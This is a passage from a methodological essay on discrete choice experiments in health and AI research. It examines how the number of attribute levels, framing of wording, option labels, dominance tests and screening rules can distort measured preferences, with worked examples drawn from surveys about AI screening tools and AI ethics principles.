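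Their data are less reassuring about televisions than about cars. The rise from 28 to 43 percent between two and 11 levels is large, but it was not statistically significant because each version had only about 110 respondents, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The television sample was also poor, since 59 percent of the original participants failed a consistency check, compared with 21 percent in the car survey.

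Orme and Hewett work for Sawtooth Software, which has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers. But the company also published several of the experiments that found large effects, and Orme and Hewett report all three of their calculations. In the calculation that averaged individual scores, the importance of driving range rose steadily from 33 percent with two levels to 45 percent with 21. Orme and Hewett fitted a straight line to the levels, so noise from picking the highest and lowest estimates cannot explain this rise.

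Comparing gains in percentage points can be misleading, because an attribute that starts at 17 percent has more room to grow than one that starts at 49. A fairer measure is how much an attribute's best-to-worst difference grew relative to the other attributes combined. For an attribute with score *s*, comparing the ratio *s*/(1 − *s*) before and after the change gives a rough estimate. Going from two levels to four multiplied the relative difference by more than 2 for the energy cost of refrigerators and by 1.7 for the price of televisions in the rating experiment. In Orme and Hewett's choice experiments, the same change multiplied the relative difference by 1.4 for televisions and 1.0 for cars. Going to 21 levels instead multiplied it by 1.6 for televisions and 1.3 for cars.

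### Health surveys and AI surveys

Health researchers mostly take their advice on the number of levels from marketing, and they seem not to have tested the effect themselves by randomising that number. *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources*, a German study of how people would set priorities among patients, recommends similar numbers of levels for all attributes. Szinay and colleagues also cite a warning about unequal numbers and an argument that fewer levels make a survey easier to answer, while more levels reveal trade-offs more precisely.

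The closest health evidence is Hoogerbrugge's analysis of adaptive conjoint surveys about meters for people with diabetes. Respondents rated the importance of each attribute and then compared pairs of meters. Relative to their first ratings, two-level attributes lost 0.37 units of utility on average, three-level attributes gained 0.09, and those with four or five levels gained 0.26. The largest step was from two levels to three, and among nurses who recommended the meters, there was no further rise after three. However, every two-level attribute was a feature that a meter either had or lacked. People may treat such features differently from quantities, and these surveys cannot separate that effect from the effect of the number of levels.

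AI surveys also mix attributes that have few levels with attributes that have many. A bias test or a right to appeal is often just present or absent, while researchers can divide accuracy or price into as many levels as they like. Suppose a two-level and a six-level attribute each have a true importance score of 20 percent. If the extra levels multiply the six-level attribute's best-to-worst difference by 1.5, which is within the range of the choice experiments, it will score 27 percent and the two-level attribute 18 percent. A gap of that size between such attributes is therefore weak evidence that people care more about one than the other.

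Larger gaps in importance between attributes are less likely to be due to the number of levels, and in some AI studies correcting for this effect would strengthen the main finding. In Denmark, responsibility ranked first with only two levels, while performance ranked fourth with three. Among the radiation therapy professionals, accuracy had three levels and still outranked workload, which had four. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey on AI regulation gave every attribute two levels, so differences in the number of levels could not distort the comparison. The effect is more of a concern in Zhang and colleagues' count of top-ranked attributes. If effectiveness attributes tended to have more levels than usability attributes, that would have helped them rank first when the results were close.

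The number of levels can also change estimated trade-off rates. In the invented survey, people would wait half a day longer for one more percentage point of accuracy. If showing more waiting times raised the weight of a day from 0.20 to 0.30, that estimate would fall to a third of a day. For the same reason, a survey that shows many prices can produce a lower estimate of willingness to pay than a survey that shows two.

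Giving every attribute two levels would remove the imbalance, but it would also hide any curve in people's preferences. In Liu and colleagues' Chinese survey, using only two prices would have hidden that the first ¥100 mattered far less than the last. Three levels are a reasonable compromise for numerical attributes, since they can reveal a curve while adding only one level. The evidence is mixed on how that extra level affects an attribute's measured importance. Orme and Hewett found little difference between two levels and three, but in the 1997 computer experiment the importance of processor speed was 25 percent with three levels and 16 percent with two. The numbers of levels of other attributes also changed in that experiment. Huber, commenting on the television experiment in the Sawtooth Software volume of 1999, preferred to copy the market and show many levels where buyers see many.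 That makes sense for televisions, but a patient whose hospital has bought one AI system doesn't see alternatives with different levels of accuracy, so there may be no market to copy.

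## Experiments that change the wording of levels

Once researchers have chosen the range and number of levels, they have to word each level. Describing the same fact in different ways, such as "95 in 100 correct" and "5 in 100 wrong", is called attribute framing. These differences in wording often change people's answers, even though they should not.

Many wording changes also change the facts being described. "A doctor checks the result" and "a doctor is responsible for the result" are different promises, and people can reasonably value them differently. A difference in responses between two versions of a survey is a pure framing effect only if respondents could infer either version from the other.

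Researchers can test wording and information separately. In *Effect of Social Norm Messages on US Adults’ Antibiotic Use Intentions*, 972 Americans read about other people's antibiotic habits. Some read that 38 percent do something, while others read the equivalent statement that 62 percent do not. Half the groups also received background information, independently of the wording, so the effect of each can be estimated separately. Most AI surveys use a single version, so researchers cannot estimate either effect from them.

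### Survival or mortality, found or missed

Veldwijk, Essers and colleagues (2016), in *Survival or Mortality*, gave Dutch people aged 55 to 65 one of two surveys about genetic screening for colorectal cancer. Both surveys had nine choice tasks and four attributes, but one stated the probability of surviving the cancer and the other stated the probability of dying from it.

When respondents ranked the attributes directly, 56 percent of those who saw the survival wording ranked survival first, but only 8 percent of those who saw the mortality wording ranked mortality first. Respondents also based their choices on survival alone more often than on mortality alone. The wording changed the estimates for every attribute, including the three worded the same in both versions.

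This result contradicts a simple reading of loss aversion. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, so deaths should count for more than survivals. But the theory also predicts that people take more risks when they think in terms of losses, and Veldwijk and colleagues did find risk-seeking choices in the mortality group. Because the theory allows the weight to move either way, it gives researchers little help in choosing a wording.

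Quaife and Chiandet (2025), in *You've Been Framed*, found the opposite pattern. They asked 752 women who were using contraception to choose between methods that differed in effectiveness, how often women had to take them and whether they contained hormones. For example, one group read that "95% of women will not become pregnant in 1 year" and the other read that 5% will. The survey software could not randomise, so women with an even age saw the positive version and those with an odd age saw the negative one. The two groups had similar characteristics.

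A percentage point of effectiveness had a weight of 0.72 with the negative wording (pregnancies) and 0.59 with the positive wording (pregnancies avoided). Quaife and Chiandet report this as an 18 percent difference, measured as a share of the larger weight. The wording also changes how much effectiveness women would give up for a hormone-free method. Dividing the weight for such a method (2.33) by each effectiveness weight gives 3.2 points with the negative wording and 3.9 points with the positive wording.

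In *Does Attribute Framing in Discrete Choice Experiments Influence Willingness to Pay Results*, Howard and Salkeld (2009) surveyed people about screening tests for colorectal cancer, describing accuracy either as cancers found or as cancers missed. The same choice of wording applies directly to diagnostic AI. They sent out 1,920 surveys and got 1,157 back. The wording changed the relative importance of the attributes only in some circumstances, but it significantly changed willingness to pay and the harm people would accept for a given benefit.

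One possible reason is that people think in proportions. If an AI tool goes from detecting 80 percent of cancers to detecting 95 percent, it finds about a fifth more cancers and misses about three quarters fewer. Describing the improvement in terms of missed cancers makes it sound much larger.

Rewording one attribute can change the weights of other attributes instead of its own. Smith et al. (2022) surveyed 1,119 Swedes about antibiotics, using three versions that stated the treatment's effectiveness, its failure rate or both. The weights of treatment duration and side effects differed significantly between the versions, but the weight of the reworded attribute did not. Antibiotic resistance and cost were the most important attributes in all three versions.

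Smith et al. suggest that the practical effect may be limited, because the predicted share choosing the best antibiotic varied only from 92.4 to 95.2 percent. This narrow range may understate the effect of wording, because when nearly everyone already prefers one option, even a sizeable change in its attractiveness changes few people's choices. Under the logit formula for two options, a rise from 92.4 to 95.2 percent requires the utility gap to grow by 0.49. The same increase would turn an even split into 62 to 38. Wording could therefore matter more when preferences are more evenly split, though it might not shift the utility gap by the same amount.

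The positive wording carried more weight in the Dutch survey and the negative wording in the contraception survey, while the Swedish survey found no clear difference for the reworded attribute. These experiments therefore do not provide a correction factor. Veldwijk and colleagues recommend measuring the effect by using more than one wording in the survey itself, which is more work but avoids guessing the effect's direction.

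### One year or three

Quaife and Chiandet also varied the period over which they stated effectiveness, showing each woman both one-year and three-year figures. If the risk stays constant, a method that works for 95 percent of women over one year works for 0.95³ = 86 percent over three years. The yearly levels ranged from 80 to 99 percent, and their three-year equivalents from 51 to 97 percent.

Women valued a point of effectiveness 10 percent less in the three-year version. Quaife and Chiandet express their trade-offs in points of yearly effectiveness, so the comparison appears to hold the underlying facts constant. If so, a displayed gap of 46 points in the three-year version had slightly less influence than a gap of 19 in the other version. The women may have understood how yearly risks add up, or they may have noticed which method was better without paying much attention to the size of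 the difference.

However, the two versions don't give quite the same information, because the three-year figure includes pregnancies further in the future, which people may mind less. Quaife and Chiandet point out that a fall of 10 percent is close to what the British guideline for discounting future health benefits would produce over three years.

Designers of AI surveys face the same decision whenever people use a system repeatedly. Suppose a screening tool wrongly recalls 5 percent of healthy women in each round. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly recall about 40 percent of them at least once in ten rounds (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Both numbers are correct, but a survey that used only the first could give a very different impression of what women will tolerate than a survey that used only the second.

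### Good and bad news in the same list

In one type of best-worst scaling, respondents pick the best and worst features of a single option instead of choosing between two options. Soekhai (2021), in *Choice Modelling in Health*, tested how wording affects this method with 192 Dutch patients who had Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder. The patients judged treatments that differed in type (medication, surgery or radioactive iodine), chance of a cure and risk of three harms.

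The researchers randomly assigned patients to one of three versions. The first used the natural wording, a chance of being cured and chances of harm. The second described everything positively, for example as the chance of having no severe side effects. The third described everything negatively, including the chance of not being cured. These are importance scores calculated from the published weights:

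| Attribute | Natural wording (53 patients) | All positive (76) | All negative (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 30% | 45% | 37% |
| Severe side effects | 23% | 16% | 22% |
| Type of treatment | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| Calcium deficiency | 17% | 8% | 12% |
| Permanent voice changes | 12% | 10% | 12% |

Soekhai concludes that attributes become more important when the wording is negative and less important when it is positive. The results for the three harms fit this, since each scored lowest in the positive version.

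The evidence on cure is weaker. Its score rose from 30 to 37 percent when "cured" became "not cured", but it was even higher in the positive version. The type of treatment is a better basis for comparison because its wording never changed. Cure was 2.2 times as important as the type of treatment in both the positive and the negative version. The low score with natural wording may therefore come from a fault in the method rather than from the wording.

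With natural wording, cure was the only clear benefit in a list of possible harms, so patients picked it as the best feature almost regardless of its level. They did so in 88 percent of the tasks that showed a 100 percent chance of a cure and in 83 percent of those that showed an 85 percent chance, so their choices barely distinguished the two levels. In the positive version, which also worded other features as benefits, the figures were 76 and 24 percent.

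Soekhai and colleagues also show mathematically that if people always prefer a benefit to a harm, the estimated distance between benefits and harms becomes infinite. They advise against mixing the two in this type of survey. An AI survey that asked for the best and worst of "95 percent accurate", "may share your data" and "may be biased" would have the same problem. Ordinary choice experiments avoid this problem because respondents compare whole options.

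### Icons and names

Researchers can also add pictures to numbers. A pilot study, *Using Eye-Tracking Methods to Investigate the Framing of Risk Attributes*, compared percentages alone with percentages and icons in a survey about breast screening. With only 15 participants, it was far too small to settle which format works better. Kjær and Nielsen (2016) compared ways of presenting the risk of death in traffic and concluded that there may be a case for showing people both types of risk information. With a combined format, the researcher doesn't have to choose which half of the facts to emphasise, though the answers still aren't neutral.

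The name of an option can have a larger effect than the format of its numbers. De Bekker-Grob, Hol and colleagues (2010), in *Labeled versus Unlabeled Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, compared two Dutch surveys about colorectal cancer screening. One called the options "screening test A" and "screening test B", and the other used real test names, such as colonoscopy. About 22 percent of the people who saw real names chose by the name alone. The real names made the choices more realistic but drew attention away from the attributes.

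When a survey names a real test, such as a colonoscopy, people also consider things they know or imagine about it that the survey does not list. Named options are therefore better for predicting how many people will turn up for a test, while unnamed options are better for measuring trade-offs. The label "AI" has the same effect. When Liu and colleagues offered Chinese respondents a diagnosis by AI, by a clinician or by both, the weight for AI included everything people associated with it beyond the accuracy, cost and waiting time listed in the survey.

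Different terms for the same software can bring different associations. In two experiments with 397 and 622 people, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022, *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*) varied only the term for a system that makes or supports decisions. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

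These were ratings rather than choices between systems, so they do not show how much the wording would change a preference weight. If a survey calls every option "AI", the term may affect all of them equally and cancel out. The choice of term matters more when the survey compares AI with a human, or when a government uses results about "AI" to decide on something it calls "an automated tool".

Some names are also more informative than others. *Phage therapy and the public* tested four descriptions of a treatment that uses viruses to attack bacteria. Most of the wording made little difference to acceptance, but a description that mentioned live viruses and killing cells affected it. People may have disliked the harsh words, or they may have learned from them what the treatment was. Both explanations are also possible when a survey replaces "algorithm" with "AI that learns from patient data"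 and the responses change.

### Ranking ethical principles by their descriptions

The experiments above used numbers in at least some levels. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used none in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*. They surveyed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia about 11 principles from published guidelines for ethical AI. Respondents imagined receiving medical treatment, applying for a bank loan or taking a course, and made 11 choices between two AI systems.

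Each system displayed four of the principles, drawn at random. A principle appeared as a heading with two or three short phrases. The table shows some of them, with the preference weights measured against solidarity, which Carroll and colleagues set to zero:

| Principle | Some of the phrases shown | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | "User privacy is respected"; "User data is secure & protected" | 0.226 |
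| Justice and fairness | "Designed to be fair in operation"; "It is possible to appeal AI decisions" | 0.176 |
| Transparency | "Decisions explained in simple terms"; "Source code & use of data is public" | 0.155 |
| Trust | "Predictable and reliable" | 0.150 |
| Non-maleficence | "Avoids any harm, even unintentional" | 0.144 |
| Responsibility | Developers accept legal liability for malfunctions | 0.124 |
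| Dignity | "Human rights are respected" | 0.077 |
| Beneficence | "Enhances well-being and happiness" | 0.076 |
| Freedom and autonomy | "Users protected from manipulation" | 0.049 |
| Sustainability | "Energy-efficient system design" | 0.016 |
| Solidarity | "Rights of workers are respected" | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that users prioritise privacy, fairness and transparency, and that developers can reasonably give less priority to sustainability and solidarity, for example in health systems. However, the ranking applies to the descriptions of these attributes rather than to the attributes themselves.

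The phrases differ greatly in strength. "Avoids any harm, even unintentional" is a guarantee that no real system could meet, while "designed to be fair" describes only an intention. These results don't predict how people would choose between a small improvement in privacy and a large cut in harmful errors.

The survey does not describe what happens when a principle is missing. Each weight measures the difference between seeing a principle's description and not seeing it. Respondents who see no mention of privacy may assume that the system follows ordinary privacy law, or that it sells their data. The second assumption makes the words "user privacy is respected" far more valuable. Privacy may rank first partly because respondents assume that a system handles data badly when its description doesn't mention privacy.

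The way phrases are grouped also matters. In this survey, the right to appeal counts toward fairness, but it could just as well have counted toward responsibility. "Predictable and reliable" counts toward trust, although most AI surveys would call it performance. Respondents always saw these phrases together with the others under the same heading, so the data cannot show how much each phrase contributed to the principle's weight. The ninth-place ranking of freedom and autonomy is therefore not evidence that people are unconcerned about being manipulated.

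Carroll and colleagues described only good features because they wanted to know what developers should build in, but they acknowledge that including ethical breaches might have been informative. The experiments on survival and contraception suggest that "user data is secure" and "user data may leak" could produce different rankings, but they don't indicate the direction of the difference.

Even as a ranking of descriptions, the order is partly uncertain. The weights from second to sixth place differ by only 0.052, and each has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance could account for much of their order. The effects are also small, partly because nearly half the respondents barely distinguished between the principles. If two systems share three descriptions and one adds privacy while the other adds solidarity, the model predicts a split of 56 to 44. A system with the four most popular principles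 would be preferred to one with the four least popular by 64 to 36.

The ranking also depended on the setting. Fairness came first among people imagining a loan application, and non-maleficence became more important among those imagining medical treatment. These differences make sense, which suggests that many respondents did read the descriptions.

Comparing countries is harder because respondents read different words. Carroll and colleagues had the survey translated into Chinese and German and then back into English to find errors, but the Chinese heading for non-maleficence means "without malice", while the German one means "no harm". The weight of non-maleficence was 0.039 in China, against 0.144 overall. The Chinese heading could partly explain this if people care less about an AI's lack of malice than about its safety, although the phrases below the heading mention safety and unintended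 harm.

There is probably some real difference between the countries, although its size for any one principle is uncertain. Translation is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because privacy ranked first overall but fifth in China, and its Chinese heading is straightforward. Noisier answers in China could have shrunk all the weights, but they would not have changed the true order.

### Three facts in one level

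Even a specific level can be hard to interpret. In the Australian breast-screening survey, the least popular kind of ownership was an algorithm "owned by an international company who profit from its use". This level combines three facts about the owner: it is foreign or multinational, it is a private company, and it makes money from the screening.

The most popular level, non-profit ownership by the Australian Department of Health, differs from the comparison level in profit status, country and whether the owner is part of government. The gap of 0.840 between the two levels could come mostly from dislike of profit, from a wish to keep health data in Australia or from trust in government. A health department could respond to dislike of profit by capping the company's fees, and to the wish to keep data in Australia by storing it there. Only trust in government clearly favours the department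 building its own algorithm.

The phrase "who profit from its use" may also have its own effect. It draws attention to a motive that "supplied by an international company" would leave unstated, even if respondents assumed that all companies seek profit.

Researchers could separate the facts by making location, type of owner and profit three attributes and leaving out impossible combinations. They could test the tone by giving half the respondents a more neutral phrase. This would make the survey longer, so a combined level can be sensible if the department is considering only those two packages. The result then applies to the packages and not to profit in general.

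### When the preferred answer is missing

Wording the answers includes choosing which options to leave out. The best-known AI example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). It collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a car could not avoid killing someone, and the participant had to decide who would die. The characters differed in age, sex, social status and other attributes, and the researchers estimated the average effect of each attribute on people's decisions. People tended to spare the young rather than the old.

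Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that visitors to the Moral Machine website could not say the car should treat everyone equally. When they added this answer, most people chose it for characteristics such as sex and age.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 80 of 100 people want a car to ignore age, and the other 20 want it to spare the young. In a forced choice, the 80 have no way to express their view. If they pick at random, 40 will spare the younger person and 40 the older. Adding the other 20 gives 60 to 40 in favour of the young. A report that "people prefer to spare the young" would describe the average correctly, even though 80 of the 100 want the car to ignore age.

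The Moral Machine team defended its work in a published reply, and there is a good argument for forced choices. If a car can only hit one person or another, "treat them equally" does not determine where it should steer. It might mean choosing at random or never swerving, and people who like the principle might reject either rule in practice. "Treat everyone equally" also sounds admirable, and respondents give up nothing by choosing it. Forced choices measure whom people tend to favour when they have to favour someone. The added equal-treatment answer shows whether they want engineers to build that preference into a car, which is closer to the question a regulator would ask.

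Surveys about AI products can leave out a preferred answer in the same way. Job seekers in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's hiring survey could not refuse both systems, so the results cannot show how many would rather have no AI. Carroll and colleagues' respondents also had to pick one of two AI systems, even if neither description included anything they cared about. In the Danish hospital survey, people could answer "None of these", so its designers could at least measure how often people found every AI on offer unacceptable.

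## Dominated options and single-attribute choosing

Researchers often check whether people took a survey seriously by adding a question with an obvious answer. In the invented survey about skin-checking tools, one tool might be 95 percent accurate, take one day and include a doctor's check, while the other would be 80 percent accurate, take six days and have no check. Economists call the second tool dominated because it is worse on at least one attribute and better on none. In a dominance test, researchers count how many people choose the dominated option.

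A person has a dominant preference when one attribute decides all of their choices. Despite the similar name, the dominance test does not detect this pattern. Someone who always picks the more accurate tool, for example, would pass the test easily.

### How often people choose the worse option

Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, reviewed 112 health studies published in 2015. A quarter of them used a dominance test, most often to check that people understood the questions. Failure rates ranged from 0 to 21 percent. Only one study had a rate above 10 percent, and its test was faulty because neither option was actually dominant.

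Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019), in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, collected results from 55 data sets. Failures were most common on the stability test, which repeats an earlier question to see whether the answer stays the same. Only 21 of the 67 researchers they invited took part, and those with clean data may have been more willing to participate. Johnson, Yang and Reed add that published studies rarely report such checks. Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,279 studies from 2018 to 2023 in *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* and concluded that reporting is still a problem.

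The logit formula predicts some failures even among attentive people. The two skin-checking tools above differ by 3.0 units of utility, so about 5 percent of people should choose the worse one. If the tools differed only by five points of accuracy, the gap would be 0.5 and 38 percent should. Tervonen and colleagues compared predicted and actual failure rates for 14 real tests. Fewer people failed than predicted in seven tests, about as many in five, and more in two. People seem to answer obvious questions more consistently than the harder ones used to estimate the model, so passing a test is limited evidence about how they answer the harder ones.

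Some people who choose a dominated option may be responding to something the attributes leave out. Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026), in *Guidance or Misdirection?*, asked 626 Americans with heart failure to choose between two implanted devices and no device. In a training question, both devices carried risks and had no benefit, yet 54 percent chose one. The researchers then told a random half of these people that the device would not help them and could kill them or cause complications. When asked again, 71 percent still chose a device.

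Carelessness alone doesn't explain that well. Genie and colleagues found that people favored the option labeled "device" more than its listed attributes could explain, perhaps because patients assumed that doctors wouldn't offer a useless one. In later questions, people who had received the warning chose "no device" more often, and their choices became about 25 percent less consistent. Respondents could make the same assumption in a survey that offers a choice between an AI tool and no tool, and correcting it during the survey could change the preferences that researchers want to measure.

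### The checks in the Australian survey

Pearce and colleagues included one dominance test and one repeated question in the breast-screening survey. Ninety-one percent of respondents passed the dominance test. Someone who guesses between two options passes half the time, so if every failure came from guessing, about 18 percent of respondents guessed on that question.

Only 3 percent of the sample failed both checks. People who guessed on both questions would fail both about a quarter of the time, which suggests that at most about 12 percent did so. If 18 percent had guessed throughout, 4.5 percent should have failed both. The other failures could be slips, or choices made for a reason the researchers did not anticipate.

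On the repeated question, 74 percent gave the same answer twice. This sounds worse than 91 percent, but the two figures have different benchmarks. If everyone has the same preferences and picks option B with probability *p*, the share who repeat their answer is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

For the original pair of skin-checking tools, where *p* was 0.62, the formula predicts that only 53 percent would repeat their answer. For 74 percent to do so, the pair would have to split people about 85 to 15. In another health study, described in the conference abstract *Six Tests for Assessing the Validity and Reliability of a Discrete-Choice Experiment*, 76 percent repeated their answer when the researchers expected 54 percent. People with settled but different tastes will repeat themselves more often than the formula predicts. Szinay and colleagues note that a changed answer does not violate random utility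 theory, which allows for a random part in every choice.

A repeated question can also miss careless people. Someone who always clicks the left-hand option will give the same answer twice unless the options swap sides. Jonker, Roudijk and Maas, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, tested both kinds of check in four new surveys and call them "unreliable screening tests". In all but one scenario, both did considerably worse than root likelihood, the average probability (a geometric mean) that the fitted model gives to the options a person chose. With two options, a score near 0.5 means the model predicts the person's answers no better than a coin toss. The comparison may favour root likelihood somewhat, since Jonker and colleagues also used a statistical model of the choices to decide who had answered badly.

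A perfect pass rate would not rule out the effects of range and wording, because a dominance test checks only whether people prefer the better level of each attribute. Someone who adapts completely to the range still prefers 95 percent accuracy to 80, and so does someone who sees the levels only as "high" and "low". Someone who reads about errors instead of correct diagnoses still prefers 5 in 100 wrong to 20 in 100 wrong. All these people pass, although their trade-off rates may differ by a factor of two or more. The 91 percent pass rate is good evidence that most of the Australian women were reading an easy question, but it does not make the estimate of 0.73 days of waiting per point of accuracy any more trustworthy for a different range.

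### Deleting people who fail

In 46 percent of the studies with a dominance test, researchers excluded people based on the result, sometimes combined with other tests. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments*, argue against doing this routinely. Deletion may remove valid preferences, make the sample less representative and leave less data for estimating the weights.

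An answer can look irrational because a respondent inferred something the researchers did not intend. Someone may choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical clinics because they believe expensive clinics are better. To support this explanation, Tervonen and colleagues cite *Rationalising the ‘irrational’* (Ryan, Watson and Entwistle, 2009), a study in which people thought aloud as they chose. They also warn that people who fail a dominance test may have lower health literacy or be less comfortable with numbers. If such a test had removed more of the least educated people than of the most educated from the Danish hospital survey, the AI's performance would have looked more important to Danes than it was, because the least educated gave it less weight.

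Deletion is also a crude way to remove guessers. If 18 of 100 people guess and researchers delete the nine who fail, nine guessers remain among the other 91, so their share falls only from 18 to about 10 percent.

Keeping them also biases the estimates. Suppose 90 percent of attentive people prefer one tool to another. If 18 percent of the sample guesses, the observed share is 0.82 × 90 + 9 = 83 percent, and the estimated utility gap falls by 28 percent, from 2.2 to 1.6. If only 60 percent of attentive people prefer the tool, the gap falls by 18 percent. Guessing therefore shrinks estimates of strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones, so it makes the weights smaller and can slightly distort importance scores.

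Whether to exclude people who fail these checks may not matter much in practice. Ten studies in Tervonen and colleagues' review compared results with and without the excluded people, and the exclusions did not change the results in any of them. Pearce and colleagues kept everyone, including the 3 percent who failed both checks, which was reasonable given the failure rates.

### When one attribute decides everything

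Scott (2002), in *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, looked for dominant preferences among 3,891 British parents and guardians who answered questions about seeing a general practitioner at night or at weekends. Fifty-eight percent always chose the doctor who seemed to listen, 10 percent always chose the shorter wait, and 7 percent always chose a doctor from their own practice. But some of these people ranked a different attribute first when asked directly. When Scott counted only people whose choices matched their ranking, 45 percent had a dominant preference.

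Respondents to short surveys can produce such patterns by accident. Suppose an attribute differs between the options in only four of a survey's pairs. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the better level all four times. Someone who weighs every attribute, but ends up with the better level 80 percent of the time, has a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of picking it all four times. With 12 such pairs, that 41 percent falls to 7 percent.

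Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016), in *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, checked in four data sets whether any set of weights could perfectly predict all of a person's choices. They found that the answer depended partly on which combinations of levels the researchers had chosen to show. Differences in design may also help explain why dominant preferences are common in some surveys and rare in others. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, only one respondent had a dominant preference.

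A dominant preference may reflect a firm value. For example, a parent whose doctor once dismissed their concerns might accept any wait to see one who listens. The preference may also be a shortcut, because comparing several attributes is tiring. Scott found evidence for both, since past experience and the complexity of the choices each affected who had a dominant preference. A firm value and a shortcut produce the same answers, so choices alone can't distinguish them.

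Researchers can ask people for their reasons, as MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues did in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?* Of their 201 respondents, 34 failed at least one validity test, and about 40 percent of these gave reasons other than ignoring attributes or simplifying the task. MacDonald and colleagues also found that no single cut-off identified people who chose by one attribute. Depending on the attribute, a person had to choose by it in 8 to 10 of the 12 main questions before the modelled probability of a dominant preference reached 50 percent.

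The third possible cause is the range. In the Australian survey, each point of accuracy had a weight of 0.022. If two programs are otherwise equal, the probability of choosing the more accurate one is

25-point gap: exp(0.55) / [1 + exp(0.55)] = 63 percent

100-point gap: exp(2.2) / [1 + exp(2.2)] = 90 percent

Suppose that someone answers eight questions with gaps of this size, and that the other attributes roughly cancel out. The chance of choosing the more accurate program every time is 3 percent with the narrow range (0.63⁸) and 43 percent with the wide one (0.90⁸). Many people in the second survey would seem to care only about accuracy, although their preferences are the same as in the first. This assumes that the weight stays at 0.022. If people adapted completely to the range, widening it would not have this effect.

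Scott's method also requires researchers to know which level is best. They can assume that people prefer more accuracy and shorter waits, but not that everyone prefers a doctor to a computer. *Applying discrete choice modelling in a priority setting*, a study of primary care, tested waiting time and diagnostic capabilities for dominant preferences but for this reason left out the type of provider. An AI survey that did the same with the role of AI would miss people who always choose the most human involvement and any who always choose the least.

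### Requirements instead of trade-offs

Some people may use an attribute to rule options out before they compare the rest. For example, they might reject any AI that works without a doctor, then choose among the remaining systems by accuracy and waiting time. The usual weighted-sum model cannot represent such a rule, because in it a large enough advantage on other attributes can always make up for a missing doctor.

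Veldwijk and Swait (2022), in *The Role of Attribute Screening and Choice Set Formation*, tested models that allow for both screening and trade-offs, using data from four surveys about rotavirus vaccination, genetic testing, flu vaccination and colorectal cancer screening. In three of the four, a model in which people first screened options and then traded off attributes fitted better than a model with only one of those steps. Allowing for screening also changed the estimated trade-offs. They conclude that researchers who assume people only trade off benefits and risks are likely to get biased results. The better fit is good evidence against relying on the weighted sum alone, though it does not prove that people consciously follow two steps.

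An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 40 percent of people reject any skin-checking tool without a doctor's check, and the other 60 percent don't care about the check. When two tools differ only in the check, all of the first group and half of the second choose the checked tool, 70 percent in total. An analyst who assumes that everyone trades off the check against waiting time would give the check a weight of ln(70/30) = 0.85 and report that people would wait about four days longer for it (0.85 / 0.20). That describes nobody in the example, because the first group would not give up the check for any reduction in waiting, and the second would not wait any longer to get it.

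The error grows as the unchecked tool improves. This table shows the predicted share choosing it, with the weights for accuracy and waiting from the original example:

| Advantage of the unchecked tool | If everyone trades off | If 40% require a check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Result five days sooner | 54% | 44% |
| Result five days sooner and 15 points more accurate | 84% | 55% |

The two models give the same result for the pair used to estimate the weight, so that pair cannot show which is right. But if 40 percent of people require a check, no improvement in speed or accuracy can raise support for the unchecked tool above 60 percent. If a hospital relied on the first model, far more patients could leave than it expected.

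The same problem arises with minimum standards for numerical attributes. Scott gives the example of a patient who cares about a cut in waiting time only if it reaches a certain target. A policy that falls short of the target has no value to that patient, although the usual model treats every day saved as a benefit. Likewise, if people require an AI to be at least as accurate as a doctor, and doctors are 90 percent accurate, improving a system from 70 to 80 percent accuracy may win no support.

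A requirement can also look unimportant if every option in a survey meets it. In the surveys in Denmark and Singapore, no AI option performed worse than a doctor, so the low importance scores for performance are compatible with nearly everyone sharing a strict minimum standard.

Some of the Australian women seem to have treated human involvement as a requirement. For the 42 percent whom Pearce and colleagues call "AI averse", replacing two specialists with AI alone has a weight of −2.957, while each point of accuracy has a weight of 0.019, so accuracy would have to rise by 156 points to make up the difference, on a scale that ends at 100. The weights imply that only about a quarter of this group would choose the program with AI alone even if it were the best on every other attribute and its rival the worst. They can't show whether those choices would come from people who would accept AI alone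 or from occasional lapses by people who never would.

Refusals are more direct evidence. After each choice, respondents said whether they would attend screening if the program they had just picked were introduced, and 12 percent said no every time. Some may have been refusing screening itself rather than AI, since people who had never been screened refused more often. Offering a program without AI would have helped to separate the two reasons.

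Researchers could also ask people directly for their limits, or cut-offs. Moser and Raffaelli (2014), in *Does attribute cut-off elicitation affect choice consistency?*, examined whether people's choices violated the cut-offs they had stated, both in hypothetical questions and with real money. This matters because people can state a requirement without giving anything up for it. Pearce and colleagues cite an Italian survey in which 94 percent said that a radiologist should always report on mammograms, whatever the AI does. Yet for the 40 percent of Australians who cared most about accuracy, moving from two specialists to AI alone lowered a program's utility by only 0.097, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The countries and questions differ, but many people who call a human check essential would probably give it up for a more accurate result.

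For a safety or oversight attribute, the share of people who refuse any option without it is often more useful than an average trade-off rate. A health service could use that share to decide whether to keep a human-read alternative. To estimate it, researchers need to let people reject every option, and to include unchecked systems good enough in other ways that anyone willing to trade would choose them.

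## Evidence that respondents ignore attributes

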